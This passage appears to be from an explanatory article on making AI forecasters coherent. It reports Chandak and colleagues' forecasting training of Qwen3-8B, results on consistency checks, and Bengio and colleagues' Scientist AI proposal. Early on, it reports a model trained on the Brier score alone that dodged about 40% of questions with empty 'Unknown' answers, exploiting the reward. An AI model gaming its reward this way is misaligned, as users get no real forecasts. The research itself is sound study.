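Models can also become more coherent when developers train them only to forecast well. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to create roughly 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer each question and give the probability that its answer was right.

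The first reward tested used only the Brier score, and the model trained with it answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. So a proper scoring rule can lead to empty answers when the model is free to choose what to predict.

Under their version of the score, a right answer with confidence *q* scores 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one scores −*q*². If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 0.10, which scores only 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with no confidence scores zero, so the model gains almost nothing by giving its best guess instead.

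The researchers therefore added one point for every right answer:

| | Brier score only | Brier score plus a point for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, with 10% confidence | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| "Unknown", with no confidence | 0 | 0 |

The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting the true probability. With this reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On new questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times larger.

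Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The reward had not included coherence, but the average sure profit fell on nine of the ten checks. These are some of the results:

| Check | Average profit before training | Average profit after training |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Implication | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
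| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Complement | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten together | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but its detailed results show 15%. Results on complements got much worse, although even the 15% figure doesn't show this. A gambler could make a profit of 0.043 from estimates of 0.50 and 0.70, and 0.063 from estimates of 0.50 and 0.74.

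Scores on the double conditional check hardly changed either, although this check had been one of the best predictors of accuracy among the 2024 models. So a model can become a much better forecaster without improving on the checks that usually correlate with accuracy. Better knowledge may make a model's answers more consistent in some cases, but nothing in the reward makes the model compare its answer about an event with its answer about the complement.

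### Building coherence into the goal

LawZero proposes to build its Scientist AI by training a model towards a target that is coherent by definition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution you get by starting with a wide range of explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

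The posterior is a single distribution, so all the probabilities it contains are coherent. Training a model to match it also discourages uninformative answers. A model that gave every possible outcome the same probability would be coherent, but it would do badly in training because it would be far from the posterior wherever the data favoured one answer.

The design also tries to stop the model from treating everything people write as true. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the training data record only that the society made the claim. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the model has to give it a probability that fits the rest of the evidence.

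Scientist AI could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations that it writes out as statements. To estimate the chance of a job loss, for example, it could average over the cases of a recession and no recession, using the earlier rule about cases. The training objective would penalize inconsistent probabilities for these statements, so in a well-trained model the direct answer and the average should agree.

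Bengio and colleagues hope this would also make the system safer. The system would estimate the risk that releasing an answer causes harm, and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. If a model understated a danger while giving honest probabilities for the related explanations, its probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalize the inconsistency.

So far the proposal is a design supported by mathematical arguments. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also accept that the exact posterior is too hard to compute, so a real model would never be perfectly coherent. Even the exact posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the initial weights are badly chosen. As a first test, they suggest training an existing language model further with this objective and checking whether it reasons more accurately.

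Potash's results for seven current models show why that training would matter. Replacing the models' direct answers with the averages over cases would have reduced the mean error for only three of them, by at most 0.07 in log-odds, and would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.64 for Claude Haiku 5.5. None of these models had received Scientist AI's training, so the comparison doesn't test the design.
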